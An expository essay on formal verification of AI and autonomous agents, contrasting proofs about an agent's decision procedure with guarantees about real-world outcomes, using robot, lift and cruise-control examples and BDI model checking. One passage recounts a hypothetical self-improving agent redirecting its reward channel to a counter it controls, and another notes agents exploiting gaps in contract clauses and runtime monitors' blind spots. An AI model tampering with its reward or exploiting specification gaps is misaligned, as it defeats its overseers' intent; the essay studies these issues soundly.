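# Proving Properties of an AI's Decision Procedure and Proving Properties of Outcomes

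## The difference between proving a decision procedure and proving an outcome

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish facts about programs. Testing checks a program on a limited number of inputs, while a proof starts from the program's text and the rules of its programming language and covers every possible input. Since at least 2005, some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have wanted proofs of this kind about AI systems. They and their critics have often conflated the claim that an AI always chooses the action its goal ranks highest, given what it believes, with the claim that the AI will not harm people. The program's text is enough to settle the first claim, but proving the second also requires premises about people, doors, staircases and other things outside the program.

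### A robot with two guarantees

For example, a small delivery robot might follow a marked path along an office corridor, using a depth camera to measure how far away things are. Ten times a second, its computer reads the camera and sets a variable named "obstacle" to true or false. The computer then commands the motors to stop if the variable is true, or to follow the path if it is false.

AI researchers would call this robot an *agent*, a system that takes in observations and acts on them. Its *decision procedure* is the process that turns its observations and beliefs into an action, here the whole loop from camera to motor command. Saying that the robot "believes" there is an obstacle means only that the variable is true, not that the robot has a mind. An agent's *world model* is its representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. This robot's world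 model contains only a path, one true-or-false value, and a built-in assumption that driving on is harmless when the value is false. The *criterion* is the formal goal by which an agent ranks or rejects actions. This robot's criterion rejects driving when the variable is true and otherwise ranks driving above standing still. A more capable agent might have a utility function, a formula that gives every possible result a number, and choose the action with the highest expected number.

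A *formal proof* is a chain of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. A *specification* is a formal statement of how the machine must behave, in terms of its sensor inputs and motor outputs. For the robot, it might be that whenever the camera data show a surface more than ten centimetres high on the path within one metre, the next motor command is "stop".

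Here is a theorem about which actions the robot selects, a *decision guarantee*:

> On every cycle, if the robot believes that there is an obstacle, it selects "stop"; otherwise it selects "follow the path".

The proof takes two lines. The variable is either true or false. If it is true, the program enters a branch whose only command is "stop", and if it is false, the program enters a branch whose only command is "follow the path". The theorem holds in every corridor because it doesn't refer to the corridor at all.

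An *outcome guarantee* is a theorem about what happens outside the machine, and it always has conditions attached:

The robot never runs into anything if the computer and motors carry out the program, the robot believes there is an obstacle whenever one lies on the path within its stopping distance, everything it could run into counts as an "obstacle", and nothing else in the corridor moves.

The decision guarantee can be true even when the robot hits things, and different parts of the system can be at fault. Suppose that a stray particle strikes the processor as the program issues "stop", and the motors receive "follow the path" instead. The robot drives into a filing cabinet. The theorem about the program is still true, but for an instant the machine was not running that program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares describe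 a less unusual hardware failure in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell. The electrical disturbance alters the protected cell, although no instruction writes to it. Someone could correctly prove from the circuit diagram that no program can change that cell and still lose the data.

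Even if the hardware works perfectly, the robot can still hit a glass door across the corridor. The camera's light passes through the glass, so the variable stays false and the robot drives into the door. It satisfies the decision guarantee on every cycle up to the collision, because it believes the way is clear and acts on that belief.

A laptop on the floor is a stranger case. The camera detects it and correctly measures its height as two centimetres, but the program counts only things taller than ten centimetres as obstacles. The variable is therefore false, and the robot drives over the laptop. Every component has worked and the robot has perceived the laptop correctly, but the designers' word "obstacle" and the program's variable of the same name have different meanings. This kind of failure is easy to miss when reading the proof, because the variable's name makes the theorem appear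 to guarantee what people wanted.

The decision guarantee as stated has another weakness. If we deleted the camera code and set the variable permanently to false, the robot would never believe that there is an obstacle. It would then be trivially true that the robot stops whenever it believes there is one, and the same two-line proof would still work, even though the robot would drive into any obstacle in its path. A theorem about the last step of a decision procedure is of little use unless something also constrains how the beliefs arise.

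### What "try" has to mean

Yudkowsky saw this, and it shapes his proposal in the essay *Knowability of FAI* (date uncertain). "FAI" stands for "Friendly AI", his name for an advanced AI that benefits people and does not destroy them. He proposes proving that if the transistors in a chip behave as their designers intended, the AI on that chip "will always try to be Friendly". He describes this theorem as a statement about the AI's search for actions. In his example, one proves that the AI will always seek to get old ladies across the street, to the best of its knowledge, but not that they will reach the other side.

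Yudkowsky says a formal definition of "try" would have to include how the AI learns a model of reality from experience, how it picks out the parts of that model that matter to its goal, and how it chooses between actions. All of these happen inside the chip, so it is possible to prove things about them. For the delivery robot, the claim "the robot always tries to avoid obstacles" would have to cover the step from camera data to the variable as well as the step from the variable to the motors. The robot without camera code would then fail to qualify. The robot in front of the glass door would still qualify, because it followed the rule in handling its data and the data didn't show a door.

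Yudkowsky says explicitly that such a theorem would give no certainty about the real world. Cosmic rays could hit the transistors in just the wrong pattern and overwrite the program with a malevolent one. Descartes's deceiving demon could have fooled the designers into seeing a computer where there is a hydrogen bomb. These deliberately absurd examples all concern the machine, and they make the gap between trying and succeeding seem like a concern only for philosophers, even though ordinary things in the machine's surroundings, such as a glass door or a laptop on the floor, can also make it fail.

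Yudkowsky (2005) had described a more ordinary failure in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a January 2005 post to the SL4 mailing list. He defined Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys", meaning a property that stays true however many times a goal-directed program rewrites itself to become more capable. He then showed how such a proof could succeed and be useless. His example is a self-improving version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. This version provably keeps the goal "maximize reward channel" through all its rewrites. The designers think of the reward channel as a big green button on the machine, but the AI might redirect the channel to a counter in its own memory, which it can raise at will. The formal definition of "reward channel" would still fit. Yudkowsky concluded, "The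 result would obey the theorem, but you would have proved something unhelpful." As in the laptop example, the word and the thing don't match, but here the agent itself causes the mismatch.

The message ends by dividing the work into four problems. The designers must specify a class of invariants that a self-rewriting program can provably keep, and build a program that proves it keeps one of them. They must also find a way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and they must intend something good. Only the first two problems concern decision guarantees in the sense used here. Yudkowsky hoped to make the translation from intention to invariant formally checkable too, though at about 90% probability, well short of the near-certainty he wanted for the transistors' behaviour.

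The same message also helps explain why people later misunderstood him. He opens it by asking for a model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability into "the Friendly space of outcomes", which sounds like a guarantee about outcomes. But his conditions concern the starting data, the starting code and the chips. They leave out the environment, and nobody could prove anything about outcomes without including it.

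### The exchange with Goertzel

Yudkowsky drew the distinction more sharply in March 2010, in reply to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then his colleague at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). Goertzel had published a blog post, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, where "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad, human-like abilities. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the first version of the post misrepresented his idea and argued against "a bit of a strawman". He wrote that the proof he had in mind "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". It would cover only what happens inside a CPU, which is highly deterministic, and therefore only the AI's cognitive processes. His example of a theorem was that "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", together with a clause that the AI will preserve this whole property as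 it modifies itself.

Goertzel rewrote the post around the correction, calling an AI "internally Friendly" if it has the right cognitive processes and "physically Friendly" if it has good effects. To show that an AI can be the first without being the second, he imagined aliens who annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1000. A provably internally Friendly AI that crossed this threshold would get everyone on its planet killed, "through no fault of its own". Goertzel thought it reasonable to assume that no such aliens exist, provided that whoever offers the proof states the assumption.

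He was interested in the physical kind, and valued the internal kind mainly as a step towards it. He worried less about the difficulty of the internal proof than about how to state the relation between the internal property and the physical one in a form that would survive the arrival of superhuman machines. Any such statement would depend on current physics, which people have extrapolated from a finite set of observations. He argued that one could at best prove an AI physically Friendly in the same sense that a scientist of the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible.

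Later in the post, for a different purpose, Goertzel sets down some notation that makes the distinction exact. In a slightly simplified form, write s for the state of the AI system at one moment and e for the state of its environment, and write s′ and e′ for the same two states one step later:

> s′ = q(s, e)
>
> e′ = r(s, e)

The function q gives the system's next state and r gives the environment's. The goal is a function G that scores the sequence of environment states over a period of time. For the delivery robot, q is the program, as long as the hardware works correctly, and r covers everything that happens in the corridor when the robot moves or stands still. A decision guarantee is a theorem about q. It holds for any e, which is why the proof for the robot took two lines. But G depends only on environment states, and proving anything about those requires r. Goertzel remarks that the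 environment is best treated as partly random and not fully known, so nobody knows r completely.

He also raises a case in which the distinction seems to disappear. Suppose the people the AI affects are uploads, simulated minds running on the same computer as the AI. A proof about the computation could then cover what happens to them, although, as Goertzel adds, somebody outside could still attack the computer. The case shows that what matters is whether the prover can describe something completely, not whether it is inside the computer, though the two usually coincide.

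### The phrase "provably friendly"

The confusion continued after the correction, partly because "Friendly" had more than one definition, as the LessWrong post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* shows. The Singularity Institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one that "takes actions that are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity", while a paper by Yudkowsky spoke of "an AI created with specified motivations". "Provably Friendly" is therefore a promise about the world under the website's definition, but a claim about the AI's goals under the paper's. Readers took it both ways. Under Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), one commenter held that a robust solution needs code tied to a proof that it "won't produce detrimental outcomes". Goertzel himself, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, ascribed to the institute the view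 that an advanced AI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably end in disaster, wording that fits either reading.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, tried to clear up the matter in October 2013 in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He began with cryptography, where the term "provably secure" had caused similar confusion. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number. The system's security therefore depends on factoring being hard, which Rabin did not prove. The proof also relies on a formal model of what an attacker can do, and real attackers can do more. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a chosen message has a much easier task. Attackers can also exploit some systems by measuring the power the computer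 draws as it runs. These attacks don't disprove Rabin's theorem, just as the glass door doesn't disprove the theorem about the robot.

Muehlhauser gave two reasons why nobody could ever call an AI system provably friendly in the strongest sense: the formal definition of friendliness might leave out something people care about, and the reasoning might contain an error. He distinguished decisions from outcomes only in a footnote, where he reported that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly". If Yudkowsky had used it, Muehlhauser wrote, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure that would raise confidence in it, "not proofs about its behavior in the physical world". He added that MIRI staff try to avoid the phrase.

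A year later a reader sent him some passages that came close, and he added them to the note. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI", without explaining it, and of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". In the second phrase the proof applies to the AI's changes to its own code, which fits his later account, but "noncatastrophic" describes consequences, and readers could reasonably take it that way. In the clearest passage, from September 2005, Yudkowsky explained that he valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, which matters for a program that will rewrite itself many times.

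In another footnote, Muehlhauser suggests that people might build early AGIs in layers and make only the top, controlling layer suitable for formal proof. He cites work by Michael Fisher and colleagues as the model. Fisher, Louise Dennis and their co-workers draw the same distinction for robots and autonomous vehicles. They verify what an agent chooses given its beliefs, and treat what then happens in the physical world as a separate question.

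On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question of whether they demand provably safe AI, a demand Yudkowsky has been misread as making. They write that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about behaviour in the real world depends on beliefs about that world, which may be wrong.

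## How a theorem about a program yields a claim about the world

Software engineers have long had to deal with this dependence on beliefs about the world, because a program that controls a lift or an aircraft can meet its specification and still cause an accident. In the 1990s, the software consultant Michael Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave worked out a scheme that shows where those beliefs enter the argument.

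### Requirement, environment and specification

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, meaning a computer with its program, from the environment, meaning the part of the world in which people will notice the machine's effects. The scheme then needs three statements. The requirement R is a condition in the environment that the customer wants. The environment assertion E describes what is true of the environment however the machine behaves. The specification S, as for the delivery robot, covers only the machine's inputs and outputs. The engineers' task is to show that

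> E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone. Jackson distinguishes this from the statement "if E and S are true, then R is true", which could itself be a further fact about the environment. With ⊢, every fact about the world that the argument uses must be stated in E.

R belongs to the environment because the customer's interests lie there. Someone who orders a lift wants the car to come when a passenger presses the button, and could say so without mentioning a computer. Zave goes further, saying that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing".

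Jackson's explanation of how a program can affect the world outside it starts from *shared phenomena*, the events and states that belong to both the machine and its environment. When the lift's program turns on the motor, the same event occurs in the computer and in the motor switch, and the machine controls it. When the car reaches a floor, a sensor in the shaft and a bit in the computer's memory change together, and the environment controls that change. If a passenger gets tired of waiting and takes the stairs, that event occurs only in the environment. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) notes that a software agent's calls to other programs are shared phenomena in the same sense.

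Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, set three conditions for a specification. It may mention only phenomena shared by the machine and its environment, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it must not depend on the future. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement that nobody enters without paying fails the first condition, because the turnstile signals to the computer when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when someone enters. However, a visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked, so the machine can prevent entries by locking the barrier even though it can't detect them.

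Sometimes the environment contains no such link. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The requirement is easy to formalise, but ordinary lift equipment doesn't identify passengers, so no program can satisfy it unless the customer changes the lift.

### The lift and the worn brake

E includes four facts about Jackson's lift. Each floor has a sensor that is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. The car can move only up and down the shaft. It starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor coming on in the upward direction. If the machine switches off the motor while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches and halts. The specification S requires the machine to set the motor's direction to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the requested floor to come on,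 and switch the motor off.

The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car rises 8 more inches and stops 0.25 inches below the floor. If the customer accepts any stop within half an inch, R follows.

Suppose the brake wears until the car needs 10 inches to halt. The sensor still comes on at 8.25 inches below the floor and the machine still switches off the motor then, so S holds. But the car stops 1.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip over the step, so R is false. The derivation of R from E and S is still valid, but the statement in E about 8 inches is no longer true. The machine does receive a sign of the problem, because the sensor switches off again as the car passes 0.25 inches above the floor, but S doesn't specify a response to that event.

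*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), course material on the scheme, lists three repairs for a derivation that fails. The engineers can strengthen the specification, for example by having the machine lower the car when the sensor goes off, though they would then need new facts about how the car stops on the way down. They can weaken the requirement and accept a two-inch step. Or they can assume more about the environment (E). This last repair is tempting because it only requires editing E, but writing "8 inches" there helps only if a mechanic keeps the brake in that condition.

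*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same scheme to AI agents that make bookings and payments. An agent must attach a formal proof to each action it requests, and a gatekeeping program carries out the action only if the proof establishes that the system's records will keep to the agreed clauses. Moving from a claim about the records to a claim about the world requires premises about the gatekeeper and the tools, as well as two others. *Fidelity* is the premise that the records stay true of the world while actions run and other people change things. *Adequacy* is the premise that any world described by compliant records is safe.

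With a budget of 2,000 euros, for instance, the clause keeps the total of recorded reservations at or below 2,000. If actual spending never exceeds the recorded reservations, it can't exceed 2,000. The hard part is establishing that condition, which depends on how an outside payment service behaves. The theorem covers hostile agents too, because it relies on the gatekeeper and not on how the agent reasons. People who want to rely on the agent's own choices need a different S.

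### An agent that ranks its actions

The lift's specification lists what to do and when. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent that works out its course of action as it goes has no such list for anyone to inspect beforehand, so verification has to deal with whatever generates the behaviour. One candidate for S is a rule of choice. Suppose that the agent gives each available action a an expected utility

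> V̂(a) = Σ P̂(o | a) · Û(o)

and selects an action for which this number is highest. The sum runs over every possible result o. P̂(o | a) is the probability that the agent's world model gives to the result o if the agent does a, and Û(o) is the number that its criterion gives to that result. The hats mark quantities inside the machine.

P̂ is not a shared phenomenon, so this rule isn't yet a specification in Jackson's sense. The rule becomes one if the proof also covers the procedure that computes P̂ from the sensor readings, because it then ties each history of readings to a command. The example of the delivery robot without camera code showed the consequences of leaving that procedure out of the proof.

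Four premises lead from the rule to a claim about results:

1. **The proof is sound.** The program, run according to the rules of its language, really does select an action with the highest V̂.
2. **The machine works.** The physical computer runs that program, and the selected command reaches the motors or the network.
3. **The agent's world model is accurate.** The probabilities in P̂ are close enough to the real ones that the action also ranks at or near the top by the criterion when real probabilities replace the agent's own.
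4. **The criterion is right.** The numbers in Û are close enough to what people want that the action also ranks at or near the top by their standards.

Together, the first two premises give a decision guarantee about the actual machine. The third fits oddly into Jackson's scheme because it compares something inside the machine with something outside it, so neither the program's text nor a description of the environment can establish it alone. The fourth compares the criterion with what people want. It is the premise most likely to go unstated, because a formula for R looks finished once someone has written it down.

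### How far errors can push the choice

If the third and fourth premises are only nearly true, we can still bound the resulting error in an action's value. Let V(a) be the true value of action a, calculated from the real probabilities and the numbers that express what people want, assuming for now that such numbers exist. Suppose that errors in the world model shift the value of any available action by at most ε, and errors in the criterion by at most δ. Then V̂(a) and V(a) differ by at most ε + δ for every available action.

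Call the chosen action c and the truly best one b. Three inequalities follow:

> V(c) ≥ V̂(c) − (ε + δ)
>
> V̂(c) ≥ V̂(b)
>
> V̂(b) ≥ V(b) − (ε + δ)

Chained together, they give

> V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2(ε + δ)

The chosen action is therefore within 2(ε + δ) of the best. The factor of two arises because the agent may overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best one. Only the middle inequality comes from the decision guarantee. The other two come from the accuracy premises, which the program's proof cannot establish.

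Suppose a more capable version of the delivery robot scores routes from 0 to 100, with ε = 3 and δ = 2. The third column below uses the robot's criterion with the real probabilities, and the last column uses the same criterion with the robot's own probabilities.

| Route | True value | Value by the robot's criterion | Robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 61 | 63 | 66 |
| Corridor | 70 | 68 | 65 |
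| Courtyard | 50 | 51 | 49 |

The robot takes the lobby and loses 9 points compared with the corridor. The bound allowed a loss of up to 10.

The argument requires the robot's estimate for every route to be accurate. Suppose there is also a route through the loading bay that is worth 5, because lorries reverse there, but the robot rates it at 90. The robot takes that route and loses 65 points. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. If the robot had a thousand routes and its estimates were exact for all the others, its average error would be 0.085 points, and it would still go to the loading bay. Someone who tested a hundred of the thousand routes at random would miss the bad estimate nine times out of ten.

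An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased. In one of their examples, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The agent loses nothing by its choice here, since the options are equally good, but the highest estimate is usually too high. With a thousand such options, it would average about 3.2. A wider choice of actions therefore makes the accuracy premises harder to meet, and a more capable agent generally has a wider choice. Ciliberto and colleagues make a similar point about the criterion, that an agent optimising within the clauses of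 a contract exploits the differences between those clauses and the intended protection.

Uniform accuracy is sufficient but not necessary for a good choice. If the robot overrated every route by 85 points, it would still rank them correctly. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives a condition of this kind for repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. When the condition holds, picking the highest estimate is optimal even if the estimates are badly wrong. Using this result requires showing that the best option still has the highest estimate despite the errors, which again means knowing something about the errors for all the options.

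Errors can add up over long sequences of decisions. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) presents a result by Dimitri Bertsekas that small errors in an agent's estimates of long-run value can't make its performance arbitrarily bad. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* state a version in which the loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of anything that happens one step later. The multiplier is 18 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for an agent that plans far ahead. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the real probabilities for the next step, and that only its estimates of value after that step are wrong.

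### What a near-best choice leaves open

A choice close to the best can still be bad. If a fire leaves no route worth more than 12, the robot may take one worth 2 without violating the bound. Foster distinguishes regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy, from satisficing, which means reaching a fixed threshold. The bound above concerns regret. If people need an action worth at least 50, and ε + δ is 5, then E must also contain the claim that some available action is worth at least 60. That claim is about the building and its exits, and doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure.

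The result also depends on chance, because V(a) is an average over possible results. The lobby's 61 points could mean a 61% chance of a perfect delivery, worth 100, and a 39% chance of a disaster, worth 0. In general, if no result is worth more than 100 and a disaster is worth 0, an action of value V can have a probability of disaster as high as 1 − V/100. For the bound to guarantee a probability below one in a million, even when a perfect action is available, ε + δ would have to be smaller than 0.00005 points. Making a disaster worth minus one million doesn't solve this, because an error of one in a million in the disaster's probability then shifts the estimate by about one point, so ε grows with the penalty.

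The lift example avoids this difficulty only because Jackson's E contains no probabilities. E includes the unqualified assertion that the car halts after 8 inches, which keeps E simple but makes it false if the car ever needs 10.

### The agent's model and the prover's model

So far "the model" has meant P̂, which the agent uses to choose. Anyone proving an outcome guarantee also uses a model, the *environment model*, which is E in Jackson's scheme. Both models may describe the same building, but errors in them have different effects.

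Imagine a lift controller that measures the car's exact position and keeps an estimate of the stopping distance. It switches off the motor when the remaining distance equals this estimate. The brake is worn, so the real stopping distance is 10 inches.

| Controller's estimate | Prover's assumption | What the prover derives | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 inches | 10 inches | Car stops 2 inches too high | Car stops 2 inches too high |
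| 10 inches | 8 inches | Car stops 2 inches too low | Car stops level |
| 8 inches | 8 inches | Car stops level | Car stops 2 inches too high |

The decision guarantee holds in all three cases, because the controller still switches off the motor exactly when its estimate calls for it. When only the controller is wrong, passengers get a bad result, but a prover with a correct model of the brake will discover this and refuse to certify the lift. When only the prover is wrong, it rejects a lift that works, which is wasteful but harmless. The dangerous case is when both are wrong in the same way. The prover then has a valid derivation of a false conclusion, and the controller's behaviour matches that conclusion until the car overshoots.

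Shared errors of this kind arise easily because the same engineers may supply both models from the same drawings. A prover might even use the agent's P̂ as the environment model, which makes ε zero by definition, so the bound looks excellent even if P̂ is wrong.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness shows only that a program agrees with its specification, both written in terms of the same model of the world. He wanted to call this "relative consistency". The proof doesn't compare the model with the world, and neither does a simulation, because it runs inside the model. In Smith's example, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960 because its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the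 moon, and Smith saw no reason to believe that writing a formal specification and a proof would have made them think of it.

This is a strong objection to saying that such proofs show "correctness", but it has less force against E, S ⊢ R, which requires engineers to write their model down where others can criticise it. Smith grants that attempts at proof often expose errors by making people spell out their model. To connect the model's terms to the world, Jackson requires engineers to give an informal rule for recognising what each basic term refers to. He admits that such rules always leave some hard cases, and that a claim about the finished system can be no more accurate than the rules. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that people can prove things about a model mathematically but can support the model itself only with evidence. For the lift, somebody has to measure the stopping distance,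 and measure it again as the brake wears.

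## Checking an agent's choices against its beliefs

When the brake of Jackson's lift wears out, the conclusion about where the car stops becomes false, but every theorem about the lift's program stays true. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have based a verification method on this difference. They check every choice an agent can make given its beliefs, and leave it to other kinds of analysis to check whether those beliefs are true. Their *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the method in most detail.

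### An agent above the controllers

The method requires a machine in which one program makes the important choices. On an unmanned aircraft, for example, that program can pick the destination and react to faults while an autopilot does the flying. Dennis and her colleagues write the program as a *belief-desire-intention agent*, a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. The agent's beliefs are the statements it holds about itself and its surroundings, and some may be false. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

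The programmer also gives the agent plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives an example in which the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money but no food. The steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten. Other parts of the machine do the buying and eating. The agent adds the last belief because it has reached the end of the list, so the belief could be false if one of those parts failed.

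An *abstraction engine* between the agent and the controllers turns measurements into beliefs. On a satellite, it might receive a fuel pressure of 65.3 from a thruster and pass on to the agent only whether the thruster is broken. The pressure can take infinitely many values, but the agent either has the belief or lacks it, so a computer can go through all the possibilities.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this with model checking, which explores every possible execution of a system. It runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any earlier choice and try the alternative. AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, whereas many model checkers need somebody to write a simplified model of the program first, and that model may differ from the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which recommends this kind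 of agent for robots, adds that engineers could translate the checked formulas into ordinary language. People without training in logic could then judge whether the formulas match what they wanted.

### What the formula requires

A traditional safety proof about a machine tries to establish

> □¬bad

Here "bad" stands for a statement such as "two cars touch", ¬ means "not", and □ means "at all future moments". The formula therefore says that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

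> □B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes that". They explain the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Read literally, it asks for more than that. It requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, whereas an agent with no beliefs at all would fit the explanation in words.

In AJPF, the formula B f is true when f follows from the agent's stored beliefs by the rules of its programming language. AJPF requires f to be a simple statement without a "not", so programmers give the agent a positive belief such as "safe" and write formulas about that belief.

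If an agent's sensors can report trouble, even □B¬bad is too much to ask. Fisher and colleagues consider a satellite that should keep to a certain path. They can't prove that it always believes it is on the path, because venting from a broken fuel line could push it off and the sensors would then report this. They prove instead that whenever the satellite believes it has left the path, it will at some point intend to return. Many of the properties the group checks have this conditional form. One for a car is

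> □(A accelerate → B safe)

where A means "the agent performs the action". Whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. This is a decision guarantee, and it remains true if the distance sensor is wrong.

### Four cases for a robot with two plans

Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* demonstrates the check on a robot much like the delivery robot, but with two beliefs, "obstacle" and "path". The robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and another to follow the path if it believes there is a path. When both plans apply, it uses the one with the higher priority. The property to check is that the robot will try to stop if it believes there is an obstacle.

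| What the robot believes | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | Neither plan applies | Neither plan applies |
| Obstacle, no path | Stops | Stops |
| Path, no obstacle | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path |

If the priority is wrong, the property fails in the last row, and AJPF returns that execution as a counterexample. A programmer who tested each plan separately would see the robot behave correctly every time. According to Dennis, the method typically finds mistakes about what to do when several things happen at once.

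The satellite software is better evidence of this, because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that broke parts of the satellite, and on physical test models. Model checking still exposed situations that the plans didn't cover. In one, the agent received a report that a thruster it had repaired was broken again. In another, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had abandoned its manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues also describe a satellite that received an order to move while it was correcting a fault, and tried to go to two places at once.

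The delivery robot without camera code would pass this kind of check too, because the model checker supplies the beliefs itself.

### The driver who never presses both pedals

The number of combinations to check doubles with each added belief, so two beliefs give four combinations. Dennis reports a study of a cruise-control agent with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. AJPF tries all 16 combinations each time the car takes an action.

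The property checked in this study was that once the car has believed it is safe, then at every later point it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The property sets no limit on how long the car may take to brake, so a car that braked ten minutes late would satisfy it. With unrestricted inputs, the check covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes and 17 seconds.

To speed up the check, the researchers assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. These assumptions leave 10 of the 16 combinations. The check then covered 1,677 states and took 8 minutes and 22 seconds, about a quarter of the original time.

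But the restriction weakens the theorem, which no longer covers every possible sensor reading. It now holds only for drivers who behave as the researchers assumed, and a driver in a panic may well press both pedals. A decision guarantee can therefore depend on premises about the world too, if the researchers who proved it left out inputs they thought would never occur.

The researchers changed the program to show how this can go wrong. The original cruise control could overrule a driver who tried to accelerate in an unsafe situation, and they removed this restriction. The changed program fails the check with unrestricted inputs because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. It passes with restricted inputs because they exclude that driver. The researchers then ran the changed program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time.

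A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the system while it operates, detected the violation. The researchers had written their assumptions as a *trace expression*, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. Software generated both the monitor and the restricted inputs for AJPF from this formula. The monitor checks each event in turn and reports an error if the formula doesn't allow it. In the simulation, it reported an error when the driver accelerated without the car believing that it was safe.

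Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, found that such a monitor needs about half a millisecond per event. An early warning doesn't necessarily prevent an accident. In their simulation, a driver could crash the car by accelerating in unsafe conditions. Dennis leaves open what should follow a warning, but mentions recording it, entering a fail-safe mode or handing control to a human. Handing over control would be little help in the simulated crash, because the driver causes it by accelerating.

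Ferrando and colleagues' version of the study makes a different second assumption, that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. They justify it by saying that a car must accelerate to reach its limit. But the cruise control can accelerate the car too, so the assumption excludes drivers who let it do so, which is a normal way to use it. A monitor is good at finding this kind of mistake because it would show up on an ordinary drive.

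There is another kind that the monitor can't find. It sees the beliefs that the abstraction engine passes on and the actions that the agent takes, but not the road. If a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate, the driver's acceleration fits the formula and the monitor stays silent. (ModelPlex, another monitoring method, compares measured motion with the physical model in a proof.)

### From believing to finding

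The results about beliefs can still contribute to an outcome guarantee. In the rescue example of Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person after an earthquake. AJPF shows that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually have believed itself to be in each of the nine squares. The researchers then add three premises about the world:

1. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same square as the person.
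2. The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
3. There is a person on the grid, who does not move.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. The AJPF result then implies that it will at some point believe it is in the person's square. Premise 2 implies that it really is there, and premise 1 implies that it then believes it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot must at some point believe it sees the person, and premise 1 implies that it is then in the person's square. The researchers confirmed this argument with an automatic theorem prover.

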